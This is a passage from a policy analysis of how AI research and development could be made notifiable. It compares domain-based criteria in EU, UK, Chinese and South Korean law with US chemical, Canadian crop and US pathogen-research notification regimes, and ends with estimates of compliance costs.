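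In July 2025 the UK Government's consultation paper *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2025) proposed changing the definition again. The change would have removed companies that merely use off-the-shelf AI internally and added development that "creates or improves the capabilities of AI", along with some other kinds of development. The quoted wording would have put an innovation criterion inside a list of fields. The government expected the two changes together to take up to 50 businesses out of scope and reduce notifications by one to ten a year.

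The law firm Irwin Mitchell predicted nearly the opposite in its *Response to the Consultation on the National Security and Investment (NSI) Regime*. It called the wording "unworkable" and thought virtually any business activity involving AI, even basic configuration or routine testing, could require notice. Law firms advise buyers on these notifications, so they have a reason to read the text cautiously. But companies cannot be expected to apply a sentence consistently when officials and experienced lawyers disagree this much about what it covers.

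The UK government largely accepted respondents' criticisms in its March 2026 reply, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). It promised to exclude routine uses, tests and modifications, and to concentrate on companies that create or modify AI systems themselves. Its list of next steps does not include the thresholds based on computing power that some respondents had requested. The government planned to put the changes before Parliament later in 2026.

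Ministers can amend the British list by regulation, which should be quicker than passing a law. But they made no amendments between January 2022 and March 2026, while general-purpose chatbots went from laboratory projects to everyday products.

### China's ethics review

China's rules apply to research before it starts. The Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review, which the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued in 2023, took effect that December. Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies must set up an ethics committee if they do ethically sensitive work in fields such as life sciences, medicine and AI.

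For most projects, the committee's approval is enough. The measures also contain a list of seven kinds of research that need a second review by outside experts. Three of them concern AI:

- systems that join humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes;
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings that involve risks to safety or health.

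A team with a project on this list first applies to its own committee. If the committee supports the project, the institution asks the local government or the responsible ministry to organise the expert review. A panel of at least five experts normally replies within 30 days, and the committee then decides. After approval, the institution has 30 days to enter the project in a national register, and the committee must check on the project at least every six months.

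This system requires approval, which goes beyond a notification duty. Its register gives the government a record of individual AI research projects in listed fields, which none of the EU, British or South Korean rules provides. A notification duty could keep the register and drop the expert review. The main gap is that the institution's own committee has to recognise that a project is on the list, and a company's committee may be reluctant to delay its employer's most valuable work. Projects can also be exempt from the expert review if another form of state supervision already includes ethical requirements.

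The three entries do not name fields as the EU's do. The second depends on what a system can do, and the third combines an ability with a setting, so they can cover general-purpose models. A chatbot with 100 million users can influence public opinion even if its developer intended it for homework and recipes. The ministry can change the list as needed. China's industry ministry kept the same three entries in the draft ethics rules specifically for AI that it published in August 2025.

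### South Korea's high-impact AI

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, classifies an AI system as "high-impact" if it meets two conditions. First, the system is used in one of ten listed areas, which include energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, the assessment of school pupils, and decisions such as hiring and lending. Second, it may significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Software that plans the cleaning rota at a power station would meet only the first condition.

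A company must decide in advance whether its AI is high-impact, and it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm this. If the AI is high-impact, the company must manage the risks, arrange human oversight, keep records and tell users that they are dealing with such a system, but it does not have to tell the government. The ministry will therefore hear mainly from companies that are unsure, because those that are confident, rightly or wrongly, have no need to ask.

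The duties apply to businesses that provide AI, or products and services that use it. A laboratory that develops a system for hospitals but never supplies it to anyone has no duties under this category. South Korea's government can add areas by presidential decree, so it could extend its list more easily than the EU could extend its own.

| | What is on the list | What links work to the list | Is research itself covered? | Who can add a field |
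|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Uses in eight areas; AI in regulated products | The provider's intended purpose | No, except real-world tests of high-risk systems | The EU's legislators; the Commission can add uses within the eight areas |
| UK | Three purposes | What the company researches, develops or produces AI for | Yes, but only when someone buys a large enough stake in the company | Ministers, by regulation |
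| China | Three kinds of AI research, among seven in all | Mostly what the system can do, sometimes combined with the setting | Yes, before it starts | The Ministry of Science and Technology |
| South Korea | Ten areas | Use in the area and a possible significant effect | No | The government, by decree |

All four AI lists would most likely miss the company that plans to train a model on virus genomes and sell it to vaccine makers, even though this is the project a government worried about epidemics would most want to know about. Virus research is not in any of the EU's eight areas or among the three British purposes, but a buyer of the company might have to notify because synthetic biology is a separate area on the British list. None of China's three AI entries fits, and South Korea's health care entry concerns providing care, not designing vaccines.

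The problem is what these lists contain, not the use of lists. EU and South Korean legislators were concerned about automated decisions such as loan refusals, and UK legislators were concerned about hostile states buying companies. Biology already has lists of dangerous pathogens and experiments, and an AI law could refer to them.

### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Rules that depend on use are common well beyond these four examples. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions without a frontier AI developer. They read the original texts of laws, guidance, national strategies and proposals, and recorded each provision on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting, noting where a jurisdiction had none.

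Prohibitions on uses of AI systems outnumbered prohibitions on their capabilities by nearly four to one. A typical prohibition on use bans deceiving voters with AI, while a prohibition on capabilities would ban a model that can design a biological weapon, even if nobody had asked it to design one. Schwab and colleagues conclude that enforcement of prohibitions on use "waits on harm", because officials can act only after somebody has misused the system.

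Similarly, governments have mostly introduced duties to report incidents by extending existing reporting systems, so the duties fall on the businesses those systems already covered, such as banks or online platforms, and not on the developers of the underlying models. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions has a binding rule requiring developers to evaluate their models. Only 22% of provisions are in binding law.

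These figures are limited evidence about notification duties. The four-to-one ratio concerns prohibitions, and a legislature might reasonably ban conduct while requiring notice of capabilities. The study also gives every provision equal weight, whether it is a sentence in a strategy paper or an article of a statute. And it leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models.

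The choice of countries may also explain part of the result. A government with no frontier developer on its territory cannot inspect a training run or interview the researchers, but it can regulate the hospitals, banks and employers that use the finished model. Anton Leicht, a critic of efforts by such countries to constrain frontier development, argues that governing deployment is what they can realistically do. A criterion based on use therefore suits these countries better than one based on research they cannot inspect.

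### Models without a field

The main objection to domain criteria is that a general-purpose model has no field of application until someone uses it. When its developer plans the training run, the model could still be put to almost any use, including marking essays, writing software and explaining how a virus enters a cell.

A reporting duty based on field of application could depend on a model's intended purpose or on its possible uses, but neither test works well for general-purpose models. If the duty depends on intended purpose, the developer of the most powerful model can say that it has no particular purpose and report nothing. If the duty depends on possible use, developers must report every general-purpose model in every field. Officials would then receive a notice for each model, but the field of application would no longer help them choose which ones to examine.

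The AI Act places the reporting duty on whoever applies the model to a particular field. If a recruitment agency adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants, the agency becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must register it. The original provider must then cooperate, for example by handing over technical documents and explaining known faults. However, it does not have to hand over the documents if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, which a developer could do in its standard terms.

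Suppose 5,000 companies build services on one general-purpose model and 4% of them work in a listed field. The authority receives 200 registrations, all after the model's release, for uses such as ranking applicants and marking exams. None shows whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, because no customer bought it for that. Schwab and colleagues argue more generally that a model acquires its capabilities in training and passes them on to every system built on it, but no single application reveals them all.

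Defenders of domain criteria can answer this objection well when the harm comes from the use itself. A chatbot creates a risk of discrimination against job applicants when an employer relies on it in hiring, and the authority can see from the 200 registrations where this is happening. A notice from the model's developer before training would have come earlier but been almost useless for this purpose. The objection is much stronger for weapons and cyberattacks, because the person who misuses the model will not register.

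A second reply is that developers often prepare general-purpose models for particular fields before the models have users. They buy specialised data, hire experts to write training tasks and test for particular abilities. A company that pays 50 virologists to teach its model laboratory methods has chosen to improve the model's abilities in virology, even if it describes the model as general-purpose. A government could require developers to report any such programme in a listed field. Developers would know that they had to report, and officials would learn something more specific than the size of the training run.

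Such a rule should not depend on the share of the training data that comes from the field, as the 2023 US order did with its lower threshold for models trained "primarily" on biological sequences. Suppose a general-purpose model is trained on 15 trillion tokens, of which 1%, or 150 billion, concern biology. A specialised model trained only on 100 billion tokens of biology has a third less biology in its training data, but it is the only one of the two trained primarily on biology. A threshold based on the absolute amount of data from the field would cover both, but it would also cover general-purpose models whose developers had simply collected a large part of the internet.

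That last problem has no complete solution, because any broad collection of text includes some biology, and a model may become good at something nobody tried to teach it. For these cases, a domain criterion has to be combined with a capability test or a measure of scale, such as the compute threshold the EU uses for general-purpose models.

### Developers who know their field

A domain criterion works much better for single-purpose systems, because their developers know the field of application from the start. Scher and colleagues assume this in their draft treaty, which permits research for specific applications. Developers do not have to estimate compute, compare their method with everyone else's or predict how important the result will be.

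Criteria based on the field of application cover small projects as easily as large ones. The drug-discovery program that proposed 40,000 poisonous molecules would have been far below any compute threshold, but an entry for "software that designs or ranks toxic molecules" would have covered it as soon as the researchers used it for that purpose. The entry would also stay useful for longer than a compute threshold, because cheaper chips and better algorithms do not change what the software is for.

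Critics can answer that knowing a project's field is not enough to know how dangerous it is. The researchers who built that program considered it medical research, and for most of the program's history they were right. A list that named only chemical weapons would have missed it until they began the experiment, while one that named drug discovery would have caught it from the start, along with thousands of harmless projects. Legislators can reduce the problem by listing particular tasks, such as predicting how poisonous a molecule is. But pharmaceutical companies predict toxicity every day in order to avoid it, so even this entry would produce mostly false alarms.

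A developer can also choose a convenient description of its system, because the AI Act defines the intended purpose as the one the provider gives in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A company that wants to avoid the policing entry might say that its cameras measure crowds in shopping centres. But officials can compare this claim with the company's customers and advertising, and it is difficult to sell a product while hiding what it does, so few products would escape the policing entry for long.

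The purpose of research is easier to misdescribe than that of a product, because research often has no customers, advertisements or instructions. Some research also has no settled purpose. A team that improves how software recognises shapes in blurred images may not know whether doctors, astronomers or armies will use the result. The test of intended purpose therefore works better for products close to sale than for the early research that a notification duty is meant to reveal.

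Other documents can partly fill the gap. Academic researchers state their aims when they apply for grants, and companies usually approve an internal plan before they assign staff and chips to a project. In China, the application to the ethics committee includes a similar statement. A notification duty could require developers to base the declared field on these documents and keep copies. To make a false declaration, a developer would then have to mislead the people paying for the work as well as the government, or contradict what it had told those people.

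## How chemicals, crops and pathogen research are notified

Governments had to decide what counts as "new" or "dangerous" work long before AI. The United States has required notice of new chemicals since 1979, and Canada has regulated crops with new traits since 1996. Since 2012, US agencies have also used lists of pathogens and experiments to identify risky research. Many of these rules now require applicants to wait for permission, not just notify the government. They are still useful precedents because someone has to check whether the work meets the criteria before it goes ahead, and some of the authorities have published figures on the outcomes.

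### The chemical inventory

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it makes or imports a new chemical commercially. A chemical is new if it is not on EPA's inventory. The first inventory, compiled in 1979, listed about 62,000 substances already on the market, which the agency accepted without reviewing their safety. When a company starts making a chemical that has passed review, it tells EPA, which adds the chemical to the inventory. Other companies can then generally make it without giving notice.

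Suppose a company develops a water-repellent coating for raincoats. Its chemists know the molecule's structure, so they can look it up in the inventory. Part of the inventory is confidential because some manufacturers do not want competitors to know what they make. If the company shows that it genuinely intends to make the substance, EPA will check the confidential part and tell it whether the substance is there. An AI authority could similarly answer questions about figures that developers keep secret, such as the compute used to train the largest existing model.

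The Act lets chemists make a new substance purely for research and development without telling EPA, as long as they make no more than the research reasonably needs, a qualified person supervises them, and everyone who handles the substance learns of any known risks. The raincoat coating could therefore exist for years before EPA hears of it.

The research exemption is narrower for living things. EPA treats a micro-organism as new if it combines genetic material from different genera (groups of related species). Researchers who want to test one outdoors must normally apply first, because it could multiply and spread. An AI law could end its research exemption at a similar point, for example when a developer gives an experimental model open access to the internet. But officials would then get no warning of models that a company uses internally to speed up its own research.

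### New uses of known chemicals

The Act's other trigger is how a chemical is used. If EPA decides by regulation that a particular use is a "significant new use", anyone who proposes to make or process the chemical for that use must notify the agency. Before making such a rule, EPA has to weigh several factors, including the amount of the chemical that companies would produce and how the use would change people's exposure to it.

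Suppose EPA allows the raincoat coating on condition that nobody sprays it. The agency can designate spraying a significant new use, which binds every later manufacturer as well as the first. Without such a rule, a second company could spray the coating once it was on the inventory. A compute threshold that covers only record-breaking models similarly misses later developers who match the record but don't break it. An AI authority could address this by accepting a type of model as known but still requiring notice if someone adapts it to, say, virus design.

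EPA and a US company, Inhance Technologies, have disagreed in court over what counts as a "new" use. Inhance had treated plastic containers with fluorine since 1983, and the treatment turned out to create chemicals covered by a significant new use rule of 2020. EPA ordered the company to stop making them. It considered the use new because nobody had told the agency about it when it was writing the rule. In March 2024 a federal appeals court cancelled the orders because the company had been using the process for 40 years. An AI rule about new uses would have to specify whether a use must be new to the world, to the company or only to the regulator.

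### What the chemical notices led to

EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* covers the period from June 2016, when Congress amended the Act, to November 2025. The agency received 2,487 notices of new chemicals, 212 of new micro-organisms and 104 of significant new uses. Officials therefore learn much less from the new-use trigger than from the one based on novelty, but the new-use rules may still be effective if companies are avoiding the listed uses.

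EPA finished with 2,357 notices in that period. It allowed 790 of the substances or uses without restrictions, allowed 1,055 with restrictions, and blocked 23. The 23 include the nine Inhance orders that the court cancelled. Companies withdrew the other 489. About two-thirds of the notices ended in a restriction, a refusal or a withdrawal.

The proportion used to be far smaller. According to EPA's *Summary of Accomplishments*, only about 10% of the 32,000 new-chemical notices up to September 2004 led to restrictions, further testing or withdrawal in the face of regulation. The other 90% were not necessarily false alarms. The definition of a new chemical was the same in both periods, but the agency's job changed. Before 2016, EPA made a formal decision about risk in around 20% of cases and dropped the rest, so the company could go ahead. Congress then required a decision on every notice.

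Companies may also have become more selective. They sent 589 new-chemical notices in the 2015 financial year, according to EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*, and 152 in 2025. Either way, an AI authority could not judge its reporting trigger only by how many notices led to action, because that number also depends on how closely officials review them and on who submits them.

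The old system was close to a notification duty with a 90-day delay, and the new one requires approval. EPA estimates that the change increased its workload about fivefold. On 1 November 2025 it had 446 notices pending, of which 144 were waiting for the company to act and 302 were waiting for EPA. At the 2025 rate of 175 notices a year, EPA would have about 43 under review at any time if it met the 90-day limit, a seventh of the number waiting for it. A legislature that turned an AI notification duty into an approval duty without hiring many more experts could expect similar delays.

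EPA's treatment of small quantities is also relevant to compute thresholds. A company that plans to make no more than 10,000 kilograms of a chemical a year can apply for an exemption from full review. EPA still examines the chemical, usually within 30 to 60 days, and can refuse the exemption. Since 2016 it has denied 370 of the 2,661 exemption applications it has finished with, or about one in seven, most of them for low-volume chemicals. These refusals suggest that small scale does not reliably indicate low risk even in chemistry, where the amount produced affects how many people a chemical reaches. The link is weaker still for AI, because a small model can have millions of users.

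### Canada's novel traits

Canada's Seeds Regulations require authorisation before anyone releases seed with a novel trait. Canada has no inventory of plant traits, but the Canadian Food Inspection Agency's *Plants with novel traits* defines a trait as novel if it is new to the Canadian environment and has the potential to affect the plant's use or its safety for people and the environment. A new flower colour would probably meet only the first condition. The agency says this lets its staff concentrate on novel products while breeders go on improving ordinary varieties.

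The breeding method does not affect whether a plant is novel. Weedkiller-resistant canola can be novel whether the breeder inserted a gene, caused random mutations with chemicals or crossed two existing plants. Phil MacDonald of the agency defended this approach in The Western Producer's *Canada's testing rules hinder plant breeders*. Breeders would soon be able to produce the same resistant canola by different techniques, and MacDonald saw no sense in regulating one version and not the other. The same argument favours reporting criteria based on an AI system's capabilities over criteria based on new training methods.

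The drawback is that breeders must predict the trait and judge how much it matters, often years before they have a finished variety. To find out how this affects them, Smyth, Gleim and Lubieniechi (2020), in *Regulatory Barriers to Innovative Plant Breeding in Canada*, emailed a questionnaire to 430 people in the field in spring 2018 and analysed 93 usable replies. Of these respondents:

- 34% had dropped a proposal or innovation because they judged that it would count as novel, while 48% had not;
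- 22% had had at least one proposal turned down because of uncertainty about novelty;
- 21% had done extra research to show the regulators that something was not novel;
- 19% had changed a breeding goal to avoid a review;
- 6% had abandoned a product that was already on its way to market.

Public-sector breeders seem to have been more likely than private breeders to drop something. They made up 58% of the sample and accounted for 22 of the 34 percentage points, so about 38% of them did, compared with about 29% of private breeders. One reason is that breeders have to keep novel plants apart from ordinary ones to prevent cross-pollination, and few public institutions can afford separate facilities.

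The survey is weak evidence of the size of the effect. CropLife Canada, a trade association whose members include makers of genetically modified seed, commissioned it and helped supply the names. The sample was not random, and Smyth and colleagues accept that they cannot generalise from it to all breeders. Yet they write that a quarter of proposed plant-breeding research is being rejected. They asked breeders only whether they had ever had a proposal rejected, so someone with one rejection in 20 counts the same as someone with 20 in 20. Opinion was also more divided than their conclusion suggests, as 27% agreed that the novelty rule encourages investment and innovation and 26% disagreed.

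The survey does show that some breeders avoid work because it would count as novel under a rule. They face a full safety assessment, so AI researchers who only had to send in a form would have much less reason to avoid such work. Confusion was not the only cause, since almost half of the respondents found the official guidelines clear and only 26% found them unclear. Breeders who are certain that a plant is novel may be the most likely to drop it.

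Canada has since narrowed the rule. In 2022 its health department announced that it would treat gene-edited crops as conventional foods if they contained no foreign DNA and met none of five safety-related criteria. The Food Inspection Agency followed a year later. Breeders can test for foreign DNA in a laboratory, which is much easier than judging whether a trait is new enough to matter. The survey predates this change, so it can't show whether clearer criteria made breeders bolder.

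### Triggers based on the method

Australia takes the approach MacDonald argued against. Its Gene Technology Act covers organisms changed by "any technique for the modification of genes", a definition legislators kept broad so it would not go out of date. Regulations list the exclusions. Yusoff, in *Regulating High-Risk Technologies* (2025), describes this trigger as preventative and predictable, since scientists know before they start whether they will be modifying genes.

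Yusoff argues that Australia should draw on this Act, particularly its independent regulator, when it regulates AI in health care. The regulator assesses the risks itself, whereas the EU's AI Act leaves much of that work to the companies. The case for an expert regulator is good, but the Act's trigger would work badly for AI. A trigger of "any technique for training a model" would be just as easy to apply, but it would cover the bird-counting software along with most other modern programs.

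The European Union also bases its rules on the method used, but requires more as the risk rises. Its *Directive 2009/41/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) governs "contained use" of genetically modified micro-organisms, which mostly means work in laboratories and closed factories. A laboratory must notify the national authority before it first uses its premises for such work. The laboratory then assesses each project and assigns it to one of four risk classes.

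| Class | Risk | What the laboratory does for a new project | When the project can start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Keeps its risk assessment on file | At once |
| 2 | Low | Sends a notice | At once, if it has already notified the premises for class 2 or higher; otherwise after 45 days, unless the authority objects |
| 3 | Moderate | Sends a more detailed notice | After written consent, due within 45 days for premises with an earlier class 3 or 4 notification and 90 days for others |
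| 4 | High | Same as class 3 | Same as class 3 |

This is the closest of the older systems to a duty to notify research. It applies to experiments that may never lead to a product, and officials hear of riskier projects before they begin, but most class 2 work at an established laboratory needs no permission. The number of notices can also be manageable. Austria received 74 notices for class 1, 137 for class 2, six for class 3 and none for class 4 in the five years to June 2014, according to European Commission records, so its officials had to give consent in only six of 217 cases. But Austria is small, and the count leaves out class 1 projects that laboratories started on premises they had already notified.

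An AI version could require one notice for each research site, records for routine experiments, and separate notices only for projects above a certain level of risk. Companies that run thousands of small experiments a day would then not have to file a form for each one. But the system would depend on developers classifying their own work honestly and correctly, and they have no official tables for classifying experiments. Biologists can start from tables that sort known organisms by how dangerous they are, and the directive requires them to apply the stricter safety measures if they are unsure of the class.

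The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, wants to stop using a method to decide which research its safety guidelines cover. For nearly 50 years the guidelines have applied to work with recombinant DNA, which scientists combine from different sources, and they were later extended to synthetic DNA. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to cover all biohazards instead and to remove red tape for low-risk research. The draft would cover natural germs that cause human disease, which can be more dangerous than anything a student makes with recombinant DNA. The use of recombinant DNA was a convenient sign of risk when the method was new and rare, but it became routine. The same could easily happen to any AI technique that a law singles out.

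### Lists of pathogens and experiments

Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results someone could also use to cause harm. In 2011 it became known that two teams had adapted the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The following year the US government adopted a policy that combined a list of 15 pathogens and toxins with a list of seven kinds of experiment. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) broadened both lists. A federally funded project fell into its Category 1 if it met all of these conditions:

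- it involved a listed pathogen or toxin, such as the Ebola virus;
- experts would expect it to have at least one of nine results, for example making the pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease, resist drugs or escape detection;
- the institution or the funding agency judged that someone could misuse the results, with little or no further work, to pose a significant threat.

Category 2 was for pathogens that could cause a pandemic, including any that the experiment might make capable of causing one. It had a shorter list of four results and a stricter review.

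The scientist made the first judgement and reported it to the funding agency with the application. A committee at the university or company then checked that judgement, and the experiments in question could not start until the agency approved a plan to control the risks. If an ordinary project unexpectedly produced a listed result, the scientist had to stop and notify the agency.

A biologist can apply the first condition quickly, because everyone in a laboratory knows which organisms it keeps. Predicting the result of an experiment is harder. The policy required a "non-trivial likelihood" of the result, as judged by relevant experts, which excluded results that were possible but highly unlikely. Because of the list of pathogens, most biologists did not have to make that prediction.

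We don't know how well the 2024 version would have worked, because the day before it was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) reports that the order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern and in countries with inadequate oversight, and required agencies to suspend such research in the United States. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and the order targeted work that makes pathogens deadlier or more contagious. NIH withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy two days after the order, when universities had already spent a year preparing for it.

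### The policy of July 2026

The replacement came more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) drops the list of pathogens. It covers work on any biological agent if the work could have significant negative consequences for society and lead to one of seven results, most of them similar to those in the 2024 policy. Agencies may not fund a project that seeks such a result, achieves it or has a "substantial risk" of achieving it. If the project only "could potentially" lead to such a result, a new independent board reviews it first.

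Several parts of the policy would suit a notification duty for AI. Scientists who apply for federal money must state in writing whether their project meets the definition. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal similarly required a statement from AI companies with nothing to report. Anyone whose federally funded work turns out to meet the definition must stop and notify the agency within 24 hours. Institutions that receive federal funds must also report each year on similar research done with other money. That research doesn't need approval, so of the policy's duties this one comes closest to notification alone.

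The new board can also check a random sample of up to 25% of the statements in which scientists say their work is not covered, which would let officials estimate how many cases were missed. If the board checked 2,000 of 8,000 statements and found five that were wrong, it could estimate that about 20 were wrong in all.

The loss of the pathogen list has drawn the most criticism. Even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will complicate the rules, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who supports stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be either too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, says it is meant to discourage all research into infectious disease. Both comments appear in Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* ("Why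 new US rules on high-risk pathogen research are controversial", 2026).

A list of pathogens can keep low-risk research from being suspended, as the case of tuberculosis shows. The 2024 policy expressly left the tuberculosis bacterium off its list. After the 2025 order, which judged research by its possible results, agencies suspended 40 projects. Huxiu reports that about half of them concerned tuberculosis, a slow-spreading, treatable disease. Some of the suspended projects studied antibodies and had no direct connection with a pathogen. Supporters of the new approach can fairly answer that a list will always miss a harmless microbe that somebody makes dangerous, but the 2024 policy already covered the worst of those cases in Category 2, which included any pathogen that an experiment might turn into a pandemic threat.

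The suspended projects must wait until agencies have issued guidance and set up the new reviews (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). In one passage, the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue this guidance, a deadline that passed in November 2026. In another, it gives them 180 days, until January 2027.

The policy mostly excludes purely computational work. It covers a laboratory's proposal to make an organism designed by software, but it covers development of the software only if a foreign organisation or country of concern is involved. The company that trains a model on virus genomes for vaccine makers would therefore have nothing to report, even if it had a federal grant. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will instead convene a group of agencies to monitor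 AI in biology. Without a duty to notify, that group will have to rely largely on what developers publish or volunteer.

### How far AI resembles these fields

AI has nothing like the chemical inventory. Chemists can agree on whether two samples are the same substance because a molecule has a definite structure, but training runs that follow the same recipe usually produce different weights, so nearly every model would be new to a list of models. A list of approved methods, as Scher and colleagues suggest, would be more informative, but the boundaries between methods would be much less clear than those between molecules. Canada's regulators manage without an inventory by comparing each plant with those already growing in the country. The EU's code of practice uses safe reference models in a similar way, but only after training.

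An AI authority would also have to decide how to treat methods that already exist. EPA accepted 62,000 existing substances without review because it could not have examined them all before letting factories continue. If an AI authority did the same, it would put today's most powerful training methods on its list of known ones, and developers could use them again without notifying it, however large the model.

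AI also differs from chemicals in when notice is needed. A 90-day review before production makes sense for a chemical because making it in quantity requires a factory, which officials can order to stop. No authority can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them. Pathogens are more like AI in this respect, since an escaped virus copies itself and its genetic sequence can be sent as a computer file. This is a good reason to require notice of AI and pathogen research before an experiment begins, as well as before a product is released.

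Pathogen research is nevertheless easier to supervise than AI research. Turning a sequence into a live virus takes scarce skills and equipment, and the most dangerous work belongs in special laboratories. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), the US federal programme for the most dangerous pathogens had registered 187 organisations with laboratories at the second-highest safety level and eight with laboratories at the highest in 2022. A government could track a similar number of very large data centres but not every group that rents a server, and Barnett's catalogue suggests that many new AI methods could begin with such groups.

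AI results are also harder to classify in advance. A virologist chooses one organism and usually tries to change it in a particular way, so colleagues can reasonably predict the likely outcome, even if they disagree about borderline cases. A developer cannot predict all the abilities that a large training run may produce. For such runs, the most transferable rule is the duty to stop and notify within 24 hours of an unexpected result, because it does not require a prediction. Classification beforehand is more realistic for narrow projects, such as a model built to design proteins.

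Finally, the US pathogen policies work mainly through grants. An institution that breaks the 2026 rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, a severe threat to a university. Laboratories without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the rules, and the policy itself says that further legislation is necessary to stop dangerous research by everyone else. The same gap in AI would include most frontier developers, which pay for their research with private money. The duty to notify would therefore have to be in a statute from the start.

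## What notification costs those who innovate

A notification statute would place part of the burden of early warning on researchers. Critics say such duties slow innovation, while supporters reply that a notice is only a form. The two sides often have different duties in mind. Innovators can face six kinds of burden, some of which are serious only if the government can also delay or refuse the work.

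| Cost | Under notification alone | What licensing adds |
|---|---|---|
| Working out whether the duty applies | Yes, even for companies that turn out to be exempt | More legal advice, because a mistake costs more |
| Writing the notice | Yes | A longer file, usually with evidence of safety |
| Waiting | None | Weeks or months for each project |
| Leaked secrets | Some risk | A greater risk, because officials hold more detail |
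| Work abandoned out of caution | Little, unless a notice leads to further duties | Projects that might fail the review or could not pay for it |
| Moving abroad | Very little | Some, if delays or refusals are common |

Notification costs a developer far less than having to wait for approval, because the developer can start work without delay. Suppose a company rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each for a training run. If the chips stand idle for 30 days while officials decide whether to approve the run, the company loses $144 million. It would probably find other work for many of the chips, but even a tenth of that loss would far exceed the cost of filling in any form.

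Companies often could not avoid notification by moving abroad. The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal covered American companies' foreign branches as well as anyone located in the United States (Federal Register, 2024). The EU's AI Act applies to models that companies offer in Europe, wherever they trained them, so a developer would have to give up the European market to avoid it. A company might do that to avoid needing a licence, but probably not just to avoid notifying the government.

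People can still abandon work because they fear what follows a notice. The Canadian plant breeders who dropped projects faced a full safety assessment. Similarly, an AI company that doesn't mind giving notice may shrink a large model to avoid the EU's extra duties for models with systemic risk.

### The official estimates

The Commerce Department expected its quarterly reporting duty to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and computing clusters. The average would be about 333 hours a year per company if there were 15, or 1,000 if there were five. The department did not convert the hours into money or explain how it estimated them.

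Most of the work would have come after the notice. A company would first send a short email listing its relevant activities. The department would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to supply anything missing from its answer and seven to clarify anything unclear. Because the department could add topics to its questions, neither it nor the companies could know in advance how long the answers would take.

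The best official figure for a criterion based on field of application comes from the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which estimates the cost of registering high-risk AI systems. The calculation has four steps:

1. The EU has 1.65 million companies with at least ten employees, and 13.5% of them, or 222,750, use AI.
2. A third of those, or 74,250, also develop it.
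3. A tenth of the developers, or 7,425, have high-risk systems.
4. Each spends at most 2.5 hours on registration, at €40 an hour, which comes to €100.

The first step leaves out companies with fewer than ten employees, although many AI start-ups are that small. The second is an assumption with no stated source. The last includes only one registration per company, so a company with several systems would pay more. The €100 covers the time needed to understand the registration requirements, but not the time needed to gather the information.

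| | Commerce proposal | EU registration |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Up to 15 | Up to 7,425 |
| Hours for each company | About 333 a year, if there are 15 | 2.5 |
| Hours in total | 5,000 a year | About 18,600 |
| Total cost | $750,000 a year, assuming $150 an hour | €742,500 |

The two duties would cost about the same in total, although the cost per company would be more than a hundred times higher under one than under the other. A short form can therefore cost the economy as much as a long questionnaire if enough companies have to complete it.

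The European total also leaves out companies that check the rules and find they have nothing to register. If each of the 74,250 developers spent one hour on this, the checks would take four times as many hours as the registrations. A test of whether a method is new or a use is high-risk requires such checks, but a threshold based on computing power largely avoids them, because nearly every company knows it is far below 10^26 FLOP.

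This helps to explain an odd dispute over the Commission's unsuccessful plan to end registration for providers that declare their own systems exempt from the high-risk rules. The Commission expected this to save 1,485 companies a total of €148,500 a year, at most 0.05% of the savings it promised from its changes to the Act. Providers would still have had the harder task of documenting their own assessment, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. Yet the German AI Association, KIBV (2026), counted ending registration among several "meaningful steps", probably in part because registration brings official scrutiny.

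AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticized the estimate from the other side, objecting that the Commission had used the staff document instead of a proper impact assessment.

Much larger figures cited in debates about AI regulation refer to other duties. The Center for Data Innovation, a US think tank, calculated that the AI Act would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years. CEPS (2021), the Brussels think tank whose researchers led the study behind such calculations, replied that critics were misusing its results. Its estimate that compliance adds 17% to costs applied only to high-risk systems, which it assumed were a tenth of all AI systems, and only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements.

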